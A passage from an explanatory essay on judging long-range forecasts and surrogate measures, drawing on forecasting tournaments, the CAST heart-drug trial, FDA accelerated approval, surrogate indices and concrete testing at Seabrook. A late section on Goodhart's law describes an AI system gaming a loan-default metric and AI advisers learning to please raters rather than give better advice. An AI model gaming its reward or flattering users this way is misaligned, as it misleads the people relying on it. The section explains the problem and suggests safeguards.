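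Etel Solingen suggested that generalists expected any country with the means and a dangerous neighbour to want a bomb, and overlooked domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts partly support this. Generalists gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan higher chances than specialists did, and gave lower chances to the three countries that did go nuclear. When generalists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast offers a simpler explanation: people without technical training underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon.

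Iran was the closest call. Specialists gave it a 52% chance on average, compared with the generalists' 46%, so counting it as a nuclear power would slightly increase the specialists' lead. The reply warns that this lead would quickly disappear if an Iranian bomb had set off further proliferation in the Arab world and beyond. The original article tested a smaller case, in which Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia all had bombs, and the specialists' lead shrank only a little.

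### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Luke Muehlhauser looked for other long-range records in a review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He collected past studies and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them, even though the forecasts in them had come due.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true, but the decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts were precise but lacked matching data. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but one of the two available sources counted people aged 15 and older, and the two sources disagreed substantially.

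Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Most studies had no simple forecast for comparison, so it is hard to know whether a correct prediction was difficult to make. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

Even perfect records would leave two problems. Without random assignment, a study can't easily show which forecasting method made the difference, and past forecasts may be about different topics from those a grantmaker cares about. Tetlock's work avoided most of these faults, but Muehlhauser wrote before its 25-year results came out. The review did find one encouraging sign in Tetlock's later tournaments, where superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance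 at 375 days.

### Writing a forecast that someone can score in 25 years

Forecasters can avoid most of these faults when they write the forecast. The forecast that more than ten billion people will be alive in July 2056 has a number and a date, but it needs more than that to still be checkable in thirty years.

1. Replace words such as "wide", "significant" and "reliable" with a quantity, a place and a date. If two people could read the same future differently, rewrite the question.
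2. Name the source that will settle the answer, including the edition, because agencies revise old figures. The population forecast could use the first edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* published after July 2056.
3. Name a second source in case the first one stops or changes its definitions.
4. If no statistic fits, appoint a judge and forecast the judge's decision. Muehlhauser's example is a question about a disputed energy technology, which named two judges and a panel of three physicists to settle disagreements. Over 25 years, the judges need successors.
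5. Make the possible answers cover every future. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises a question that offered three scenarios for AI in 2030 and no way to reject all of them.
6. Give a probability, and allow small ones. Tetlock's forecasters could not distinguish 4% from zero.
7. Record a simple rival forecast on the same day, such as no change or a continuation of the current trend.
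8. Decide who will do the scoring and when, and store the question, the reasons and a copy of the current data where that person will find them.

A forecast can meet all these conditions and still be of little use. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes a set of precise questions about AI in 2030, such as software's share of the American economy, that had little connection to any decision. It helps to start from a decision someone will have to make and ask which future fact would change it.

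### The first results of a tournament about the next century

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to build a better record. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October 2022, forecasting threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers set 172 questions with short, medium and long horizons so that they could later compare the same people's scores at each horizon. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

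The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

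Forecasters did badly on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

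The four results aren't independent mistakes, because faster progress in language models raised all of them together. Forecasters also didn't underestimate technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide carbon capture machines would remove in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

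The tournament also tested whether short-run accuracy can identify the people to trust about the long run, and so far it can't. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had shared a view of those risks, that view would have gained some credibility, but they disagreed about as much as everyone else. A stronger test requires medium-term scores from the same people, and the next questions resolve in 2030.

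### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

Newer forecasts have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it by less. In a survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Prize Problems, found by AI agents.

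Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

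Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who work at the organisation that published the scenario, found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

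Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem in these misses. There is a reasonable statistical case for that view. Suppose forecasters cover ten independent fields and correctly give each a 10% chance of an unexpected burst of progress. The chance that at least one field has a burst is then

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

In that field, dozens of forecasts would turn out too low at once. Anyone who looked only at that field would conclude the forecasters were biased, even though their probabilities were right.

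This explains one bad period better than it explains repeated ones. Forecasters could see each year's results before making the next year's forecasts, yet leading human and AI forecasters were too low again in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low. But Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, which suggests they were ordinary errors that prompt feedback can fix. A forecaster who makes the same errors about 2054 may not find out in time to correct them.

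Skill at forecasting one subject may also not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, held up, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more to how AI develops from now on, which would make a good record on AI capabilities less of a guide.

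### Forecasts about policies

A forecast about a policy may never resolve, because nobody sees the result of an option that a government rejects. Poast gives the example of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to major instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead. Poast argues that the forecast was therefore quite accurate, but it seems fairer to call it untested, since nobody has seen what Europe would have been like without NATO.

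Even when the condition does come true, the result may not show what the policy caused, as with the city that cuts its police budget in a recession. The error can be large enough to reverse the answer. Suppose governments impose sanctions mostly on countries that are already close to building a nuclear weapon:

| | Countries | Under sanctions | Chance of a bomb with sanctions | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
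| Close to a bomb | 20 | 16 | 40% | 50% |
| Far from a bomb | 80 | 8 | 4% | 5% |

Sanctions reduce the risk by a fifth in both groups. Yet 28% of sanctioned countries can be expected to get a bomb, compared with about 7% of the others. A forecaster who gives a sanctioned country a 28% chance of getting a bomb is correct and will score well. But a government that took the difference between the two percentages as the effect of sanctions would conclude that sanctions quadruple the risk.

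Statisticians use different notation for the two questions. The conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens, whatever the reason. The causal probability $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$ is the chance of $Y$ if someone imposes $X$ regardless of the circumstances. In this example, $P(Y \mid X)$ is 28%, but $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$, the risk if all 100 countries faced sanctions, is 11.2%. The risk if none of them faced sanctions is 14%.

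One way to get from the first to the second is to ask separately about countries that are close to a bomb and countries that are far from one. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could do this with many background facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for an AI. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that matters. It's also hard to test, because only one of those combinations will turn out to be true.

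### Replaying a game to see the other outcome

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports the first results from the institute's work with Freeciv, in which researchers replay a saved game with one thing changed. They stopped a game at turn 60, gave the forecaster a report on each civilisation's cities, technology and money, and asked about points 30 to 210 turns ahead. For causal questions, they turned a civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold, and scored forecasts for the changed and unchanged games separately.

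They also checked whether a model was reacting to the change itself or just to the word "if". Adding a condition that changed nothing barely moved Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165, while the change to a republic raised it to 0.360. The model was therefore reacting to more than the wording, but the score doesn't show that it reacted well, since always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

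Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and they have not yet released the part that would measure ordinary conditional forecasts. It would use many games in which some civilisations become republics on their own. Comparing these with the games where researchers impose the change would show how often a model confuses an ordinary conditional forecast with a forecast of what happens when the change is imposed.

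Researchers can also use the game to test long forecasts without a long wait. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns. The models were also overconfident. For each civilisation's treasury, they gave a low figure that the true amount should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, the true amount fell below that figure about half the time, according to results that Lee and colleagues cite from *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026).

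Restarting a game could solve another problem that Tetlock and colleagues raise. History happens only once, so nobody can tell whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was tiny or whether the world was lucky. Lee and colleagues propose playing the same game many times with different chance events and scoring a forecast against how often the event occurs. Researchers could then check a single forecast of 5% without needing hundreds of similar forecasts to compare it with.

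The game is simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules, while a real government under sanctions can look for new trading partners or hide its weapons programme.

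## Using an early measurement in place of the final outcome

A surrogate is an early measurement that people use in place of a late outcome. Oncologists measure whether a tumour shrinks because survival takes years to observe, and engineers soak a bar of mortar for two weeks because concrete can take decades to crack. Unlike a simulated game, a surrogate comes from the real patient or material. People who use a surrogate have to assume that whatever improves it also improves the outcome, and they have to wait for the outcome to check that assumption.

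### Prentice's criterion

The best-known definition comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who published it in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains it, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome, such as death within five years. The two central conditions are then

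$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The left-hand condition requires the surrogate to predict the outcome. The right-hand one is much harder to meet. Once you know a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received must not change your estimate of the risk, so the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate. (Prentice wrote the conditions with death rates over time instead of probabilities, and added that a change in the surrogate must change the average risk.)

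A surrogate can predict survival very well and still fail the right-hand condition. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 heart patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and the surrogate is the number of extra heartbeats:

| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 of 400 die (5%) | 90 of 600 die (15%) | 110 of 1,000 die (11%) |
| Drug | 108 of 900 die (12%) | 22 of 100 die (22%) | 130 of 1,000 die (13%) |

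In both groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die. The drug more than doubles the number of patients with few extra beats, from 400 to 900. Based on the placebo group's death rates for patients with few and many extra beats, we would expect 60 deaths on the drug. But the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by seven percentage points through an effect that the heartbeat count doesn't capture, so 130 die. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

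Few surrogates can fully meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guide for clinical trials, considers the criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. Researchers often apply a looser version, such as the four conditions listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis. The last condition is that the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small trial can meet this condition simply because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

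A more demanding check compares treatments instead of patients. If twenty past trials measured both the surrogate and the outcome, a researcher can see whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also saved the most lives. This check would expose the drug in the table, but it requires twenty trials that have already run to the end.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

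The standard example of a failed surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can turn into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed them already existed. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. CAST began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death.

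The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked the heartbeat. The drug suppressed extra beats in about three-quarters of the patients, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to drug or placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to treatment on the surrogate measure.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The review gives relative risks of 2.5 for death from any cause and 3.6 for death from an abnormal rhythm, but these come from the 1989 interim analysis. The final counts give about 2.4 and 2.6, which are lower but still far from what doctors had expected.

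The drugs suppressed the extra beats but made some hearts more likely to develop a fatal rhythm. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on it.

CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, so it doesn't show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone with an irregular heartbeat. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying the result to other heart conditions. Similarly, a surrogate that works in one group of patients may not work in another.

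People also disagree about why doctors trusted the surrogate for so long. The usual lesson is that a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a trial. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the episode was mainly a case of bias from drug company funding. Both explanations can be true, because a company that sells a drug has a reason to promote any early measurement the drug improves.

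### How the FDA uses surrogates for cancer drugs

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which allows some drugs onto the market because they improve a surrogate. A drug for a serious illness that lacks good treatments can qualify if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial goes well, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it doesn't, the agency can withdraw the approval.

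Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked what became of these promises. They looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug against one type of cancer, and all with more than five years of follow-up:

| Result of the confirmatory trial | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43%) |
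| No improvement in either | 19 (41%) |
| No result yet | 7 (15%) |

Some of the 19 drugs that showed no improvement may still work. A trial can miss a real benefit if it has too few patients, or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse.

AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that the FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. At least nine therefore got regular approval without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. This is possible because the confirmatory trial may itself measure a surrogate. According to RAPS (2024), a news service for regulatory professionals, Liu and colleagues also examined a wider set of 129 approvals from January 2013 to July 2023. They found that 29 of 48 conversions (60%) relied on surrogates rather than the final outcome.

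The agency withdrew ten of the 46 approvals, and trials for another seven were still running after a median of 6.3 years. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the study period, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Part of the fall in withdrawal times may be due to short follow-up. A drug approved in 2017 could not have shown a 9.9-year wait by 2023, so the slow withdrawals among recent approvals are not yet in the data. Short follow-up also makes recent conversions look quicker than they are, so the rise in conversion times is probably real.

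Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and companies must report on progress every 180 days. The changes also let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly, according to an FDA spokesperson quoted by HealthDay (2024). These rules address late trials more than weak surrogates, since a company can still use a second surrogate to confirm the first if the FDA accepts it.

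### Patients who would otherwise have waited

The main argument for surrogates is that some patients would die during the wait for better evidence. For example, the FDA gave imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, accelerated approval in May 2001 because it removed most or all of the cancerous cells from many patients' blood and bone marrow. In a later report, which patients who took the drug in 2001 could not have waited for, about 83% of newly diagnosed patients who started on it were alive after ten years.

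A simple calculation shows when early access is worth the risk. Suppose 10,000 people a year develop a cancer, and a surrogate brings new drugs to them 3.6 years sooner. That is 36,000 patients for each drug. If a drug that works prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients, early approval saves 3,600 lives. If a drug that fails causes 5 extra deaths per 100, about as many as in CAST, early approval costs 1,800. With a share $p$ of drugs that work, early approval saves lives on average when

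$$3{,}600\,p > 1{,}800\,(1-p) \quad \Rightarrow \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Under these assumptions, a success rate of 43% would be enough, but 30% would not. Few failed cancer drugs are likely to be as harmful as the drugs in CAST, which would lower the threshold, but many successful ones prolong life by only a few months, which would raise it. The calculation leaves out price, side effects and any effective treatment that patients give up to take the new drug. Still, it shows why a surrogate that is often wrong can be worth using, especially when patients have no good alternative.

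### Combining several early measures into an index

Economists face the same delay with social programmes, whose effects on earnings can take decades to appear. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one prediction of the final outcome. If one measure misses part of a programme's effect, another may capture it.

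The method needs two datasets. One is an experiment that has recorded early results but not late ones. The other is an older set of records that contains both. A researcher uses the older records to estimate the average late outcome $Y$ for people with given early measures $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The researcher then calculates $\mu$ for everyone in the experiment and compares the average for people who received the programme ($A = 1$) with the average for those who did not ($A = 0$):

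$$\text{predicted long-run effect} = E[\mu(S,X) \mid A = 1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid A = 0]$$

For example, older records might show that each extra dollar of first-year earnings is associated with an extra 60 cents of annual earnings later in life, and that having a job after 18 months is associated with another $4,000 a year. If a training programme raises first-year earnings by $500 on average and employment after 18 months by 10 percentage points, the predicted long-run gain is $0.6 \times 500 + 4{,}000 \times 0.10 = 700$ dollars a year.

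*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the prediction. First, no hidden factor can influence both who gets the programme and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Second, the programme must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, as Prentice required. Third, the link between early and late results must be the same in the experiment as in the older records.

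Adding more early measures makes the middle assumption more plausible, but it doesn't remove a hidden common cause. Suppose motivated people earn more both in their first year and later in life, and this explains half of the 60 cents. The $500 gain in first-year earnings would then lead to a later gain of only $150 a year, instead of $300. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of error leads to overestimates and can even make a loss look like a gain. For example, a change to a website might increase how much people use it this week but drive more of them away over the year.

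Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. With employment data from the first 18 months, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual results. The error is smaller because the index excludes chance events in later years that are unrelated to the programme.

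*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a separate test in which the Boston Globe offered discounts to digital subscribers to reduce cancellations. The researchers waited 18 months for the actual revenue and compared it with the index's predictions at each stage. With more than one month of data, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were statistically indistinguishable from the actual effect. They also used the index to choose each subscriber's discount. Choosing discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months instead did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice, so the index's weighting of early results mattered as well as the results themselves.

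The newspaper's early measures were unusually close to its outcome, since first-month revenue is part of 18-month revenue. Many companies use an even simpler method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". They take the short-run effect on some measure, sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect on the same measure. This can work when effects fade or grow at a steady rate.

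A surrogate index still depends on a long wait, because it relies on older records of people whose late outcomes are already known. To predict earnings thirty years after a programme, a researcher needs early measurements taken at least thirty years ago and has to assume that such measurements still predict earnings in the same way.

### A late gain and a late loss

Two large experiments show that early results can be wrong in either direction. Moving to Opportunity began in 1994 and enrolled about 4,600 families living in public housing in five American cities. A lottery gave some of them a voucher they could use only in a neighbourhood with little poverty. After 10 to 15 years, researchers found improvements in adults' physical and mental health, but no clear gain in adults' earnings or children's test scores.

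In 2016, Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz used tax records to report the children's earnings as adults. Those who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and whose families used the voucher, earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children without one, a gain of roughly $3,500 a year. Children who were already teenagers gained nothing and may have lost slightly, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives and they had little time in the new neighbourhood. An index built from test scores would have predicted almost no gain for the younger children.

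In a trial of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme, an early gain was followed by worse results later. The state programme for four-year-olds had more applicants than places, so researchers assigned 2,990 children from low-income families by lottery. In a subgroup of 1,076 whom the researchers tested themselves, children with a place did better at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, but the others caught up during kindergarten. By third grade, the children who had won a place had lower scores on state tests. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gap was largest in sixth grade, when these children also had more disciplinary problems and worse attendance.

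Pre-kindergarten may have taught letters and numbers that the other children learned a year later anyway. The early test would then have measured a head start instead of a lasting ability. This could explain why the advantage disappeared, but not why it turned into a disadvantage.

Sixth-grade scores are also a surrogate for how the children will do as adults. A lottery-based study of public preschools in Boston found no detectable effect on state test scores but an increase in college attendance. The Tennessee results are therefore good evidence that the end-of-year test was a poor guide to later schooling, but weaker evidence about the children's adult lives. Those may turn out better than the test scores suggest, as happened in Moving to Opportunity.

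### Concrete that passes in the laboratory and cracks outdoors

Concrete gives a clearer test of surrogates because researchers can leave blocks outdoors for decades and measure them. In some concrete, alkalis from the cement react with silica in the aggregate (sand and stone) to form a gel that absorbs water, swells and cracks the concrete. This alkali-silica reaction generally takes 5 to 25 years to appear, according to CP Tech Center's *T-FAST* (2026), so builders need a faster way to identify and reject reactive aggregate.

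The quickest of the common tests takes about two weeks. A technician makes small mortar bars with the aggregate, soaks them in sodium hydroxide at 80°C for 14 days, and rejects the aggregate if the bars lengthen by more than 0.10%. A slower test keeps larger concrete prisms above water at 38°C. It lasts one year for plain aggregate and two years for a mixture with an ingredient that should prevent the reaction, such as fly ash from power stations. The limit for lengthening is 0.04%.

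ASPIRE's *Can Chemistry Solve a Serious Distress Problem* (2021) compares how often each test's verdict on an aggregate matches the behaviour of outdoor blocks:

| Test | Duration | Agrees with outdoor blocks | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar bars in hot solution | 14 days | 68% | 32% |
| Small concrete prisms in hot solution | 56 days | 75% | 25% |
| Concrete prisms above water | 1 year | 71% | 29% |
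| Chemical test (T-FAST) | 21 days | 88% | 12% |

The one-year test takes 26 times as long as the two-week test but agrees with the blocks only three percentage points more often, so a slower surrogate isn't necessarily much better. However, the agreement rates count two kinds of error together, and the two-week test makes both. It sometimes rejects sound aggregate, which costs money, and sometimes accepts reactive aggregate, which can ruin a bridge.

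The figures for the chemical test come from the government laboratory that developed it. Its researchers raised the agreement to 100% by correcting for the effect of sand in the concrete, but that correction needs testing on new aggregates. The CP Tech Center brief, co-written by two of the developers, recommends the test for detecting reactive material but warns against using it alone to predict how concrete will perform.

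The slower test does much worse on mixtures with preventive ingredients. NCHRP's *Alkali-Silica Reactivity Potential and Mitigation*, a review for American highway agencies, describes mixtures in Austin, Texas, that contained one highly reactive sand and various preventive ingredients. More than 60% of them passed the two-year test but expanded harmfully in outdoor blocks within ten years. In Ottawa, about half of the mixtures that passed the test were expanding harmfully after 15 years.

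The researchers once had good reason to trust the test. In one Ottawa study, it reliably predicted how blocks with preventive ingredients would behave at ten years, but it was less accurate at twenty. Blocks that had not cracked at ten years could still crack later, so their outcomes were not yet final, like those of the bank's youngest loans.

The outdoor blocks are an imperfect benchmark too. Researchers added alkali to most of them, and these blocks may contain two or three times as much as ordinary highway concrete, so they probably crack sooner and more often than real bridges. Drimalas, Folliard and colleagues (2023), who ran the project behind the review, made new blocks with less alkali to provide a better benchmark, but they expected no visible damage until after the project had ended.

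Other researchers have tried to improve the prediction without a new test. Bergmann and Sanchez (2026), in *Report of RILEM TC 301-ASR*, combined laboratory results with a site's temperature and humidity and the concrete's alkali content. Running the laboratory tests for longer added almost nothing to their model's accuracy. It classified 75% of 44 cases correctly using the 14-day mortar result and 77% using the five-day result. With the concrete prisms, it classified 78% of 67 cases correctly after either 28 or 270 days. But these figures seem to come from the same cases used to fit the model, and the blocks had been outdoors for an average of only six to eight years, so some that counted as sound may still crack.

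The 56-day test may be better at catching bad mixtures. In one study that the NCHRP review describes, it flagged 14 of 15 mixtures, most of which had passed an older test and then cracked outdoors. The researchers had picked the mixtures largely because they had cracked, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound mixture.

### The cracks at Seabrook

The builders of the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire checked its concrete aggregate with a chemical test and a microscopic examination, the accepted methods of the time. Neither predicted an alkali-silica reaction. The plant opened in 1990. In 2009, staff found cracks in the walls of an underground tunnel that carries electrical cables, and tests of concrete samples confirmed the reaction in 2010. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reactive Solutions* reports that the concrete had lost 22% of its compressive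 strength. The committee responsible for the aggregate tests has since warned that they can miss aggregate that reacts slowly, as Seabrook's did.

The earlier pass also delayed the diagnosis. Nuclear Engineering International's *Keeping a watching brief* explains that the plant's operator, NextEra, assumed its choice of materials had ruled out the reaction, so it first attributed the cracks to shrinkage. Inspectors had not been looking for anything else.

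By September 2024, the reaction had affected 28 structures at the plant, and six of them no longer met the terms of the plant's licence. The operator can brace a wall or add steel plates, but stopping the reaction would require replacing the concrete.

The plant is still running, and its licence now lasts until 2050. In September 2025, an expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that Seabrook could operate safely, because the reaction is slow, the structures have ample spare strength and staff monitor them. The loss of compressive strength was a poor surrogate for the strength of a whole wall. NextEra had paid for tests on large reinforced specimens resembling the plant's walls, and these lost no capacity up to the highest expansion tested.

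Those specimens are also surrogates, and they cover only a limited amount of expansion. The committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Alkali-Silica Reaction Phenomenon* (2025) warns that the walls may eventually expand beyond that range and recommends more tests. A consultant for a local citizens' group argued that a different set of experiments represented the plant better and that earlier conclusions about its safety may have been premature. The commission's staff disagreed because those experiments did not reproduce the plant's structures. The dispute is about which early measurement best predicts how the walls will behave in an earthquake, which none of the parties can check directly.

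### Choosing a surrogate

These cases suggest several checks before anyone relies on an early measurement:

1. Name the final outcome, and the date when someone will measure it. A surrogate that another surrogate confirms, as with many cancer drugs, may never be compared with survival.
2. List the ways in which the treatment could affect the outcome without changing the surrogate. For the heart drugs, the list should have included new and more dangerous rhythms.
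3. Compare past treatments as well as individuals. It isn't enough that people with better early measurements do better later.
4. Check that the evidence comes from similar people, treatments and conditions. A test that works for plain aggregate may fail for mixtures with fly ash.
5. Find out how old the cases were when someone validated the surrogate. Ten years was too short for concrete.
6. Count missed failures and false alarms separately, and decide how much of each is acceptable.
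7. Combine measures that are likely to fail for different reasons. Ten school tests that all measure early reading may share the same mistake.
8. Keep following a random sample until the final outcome, and decide in advance what result would make you abandon the surrogate.

### Training a system to raise the surrogate

A surrogate can pass all these checks and still fail once a system learns to raise it. Measures in general tend to become unreliable when people use them as targets, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

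In the earlier loan example, 15 of every 1,000 borrowers default in the first three months and 60 default over the whole year. The bank can predict the year's total by multiplying early defaults by four, as long as nobody tries to influence the early defaults. If it trains an AI system to design loans with as few early defaults as possible, the system could offer every borrower the three-month payment holiday. The bank would then predict no defaults for the year, but the same 60 borrowers would default later.

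Prentice's criterion helps explain what went wrong, because its condition $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ holds only for particular treatments $Z$. The bank's records showed that it held for the kinds of loan the bank had already made. Training searches for new kinds of loan and favours those that most improve the surrogate, whether or not they improve the outcome.

A search can find exceptions that an ordinary check would miss. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to a loan. Of these, 990 prevent at most five early defaults each, and every early default they prevent is a real improvement. The other ten, like the payment holiday, remove all fifteen early defaults but prevent none in the long run. An analyst who tests 50 changes at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten, and would then probably conclude that the surrogate is sound. A system that picks the change with the fewest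 early defaults will always choose one of the ten.

In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesale business, rewarding single purchases lowered profit over the quarter. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, whether or not the model intended any deception. User ratings of an AI system's advice can have the same problem, because a system can learn to please people without giving better advice.

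More data from before training can't fully solve this, because the system may find strategies that nobody had tried. The bank can instead keep some early measures out of the reward, such as borrowers' savings or other debts, and watch whether they improve along with early repayment. It can also limit how far each round of training changes the loans, and follow a random sample of the new loans for the full year before the next round, though this brings back some of the delay the surrogate was meant to avoid.

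## Judging answers and advice before any outcome is known

People can use a surrogate only if they can measure something relevant early. For a forecast about 2056, or a policy that no government has tried, there may be nothing to measure, so an evaluator has only the answer itself to work with. The evaluator can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, compare them with other people's, examine the reasoning behind them, or simulate what would happen if someone acted on them. These methods all give a score within hours or days, but any of them can give a high score to a wrong answer.

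### Probabilities that contradict each other

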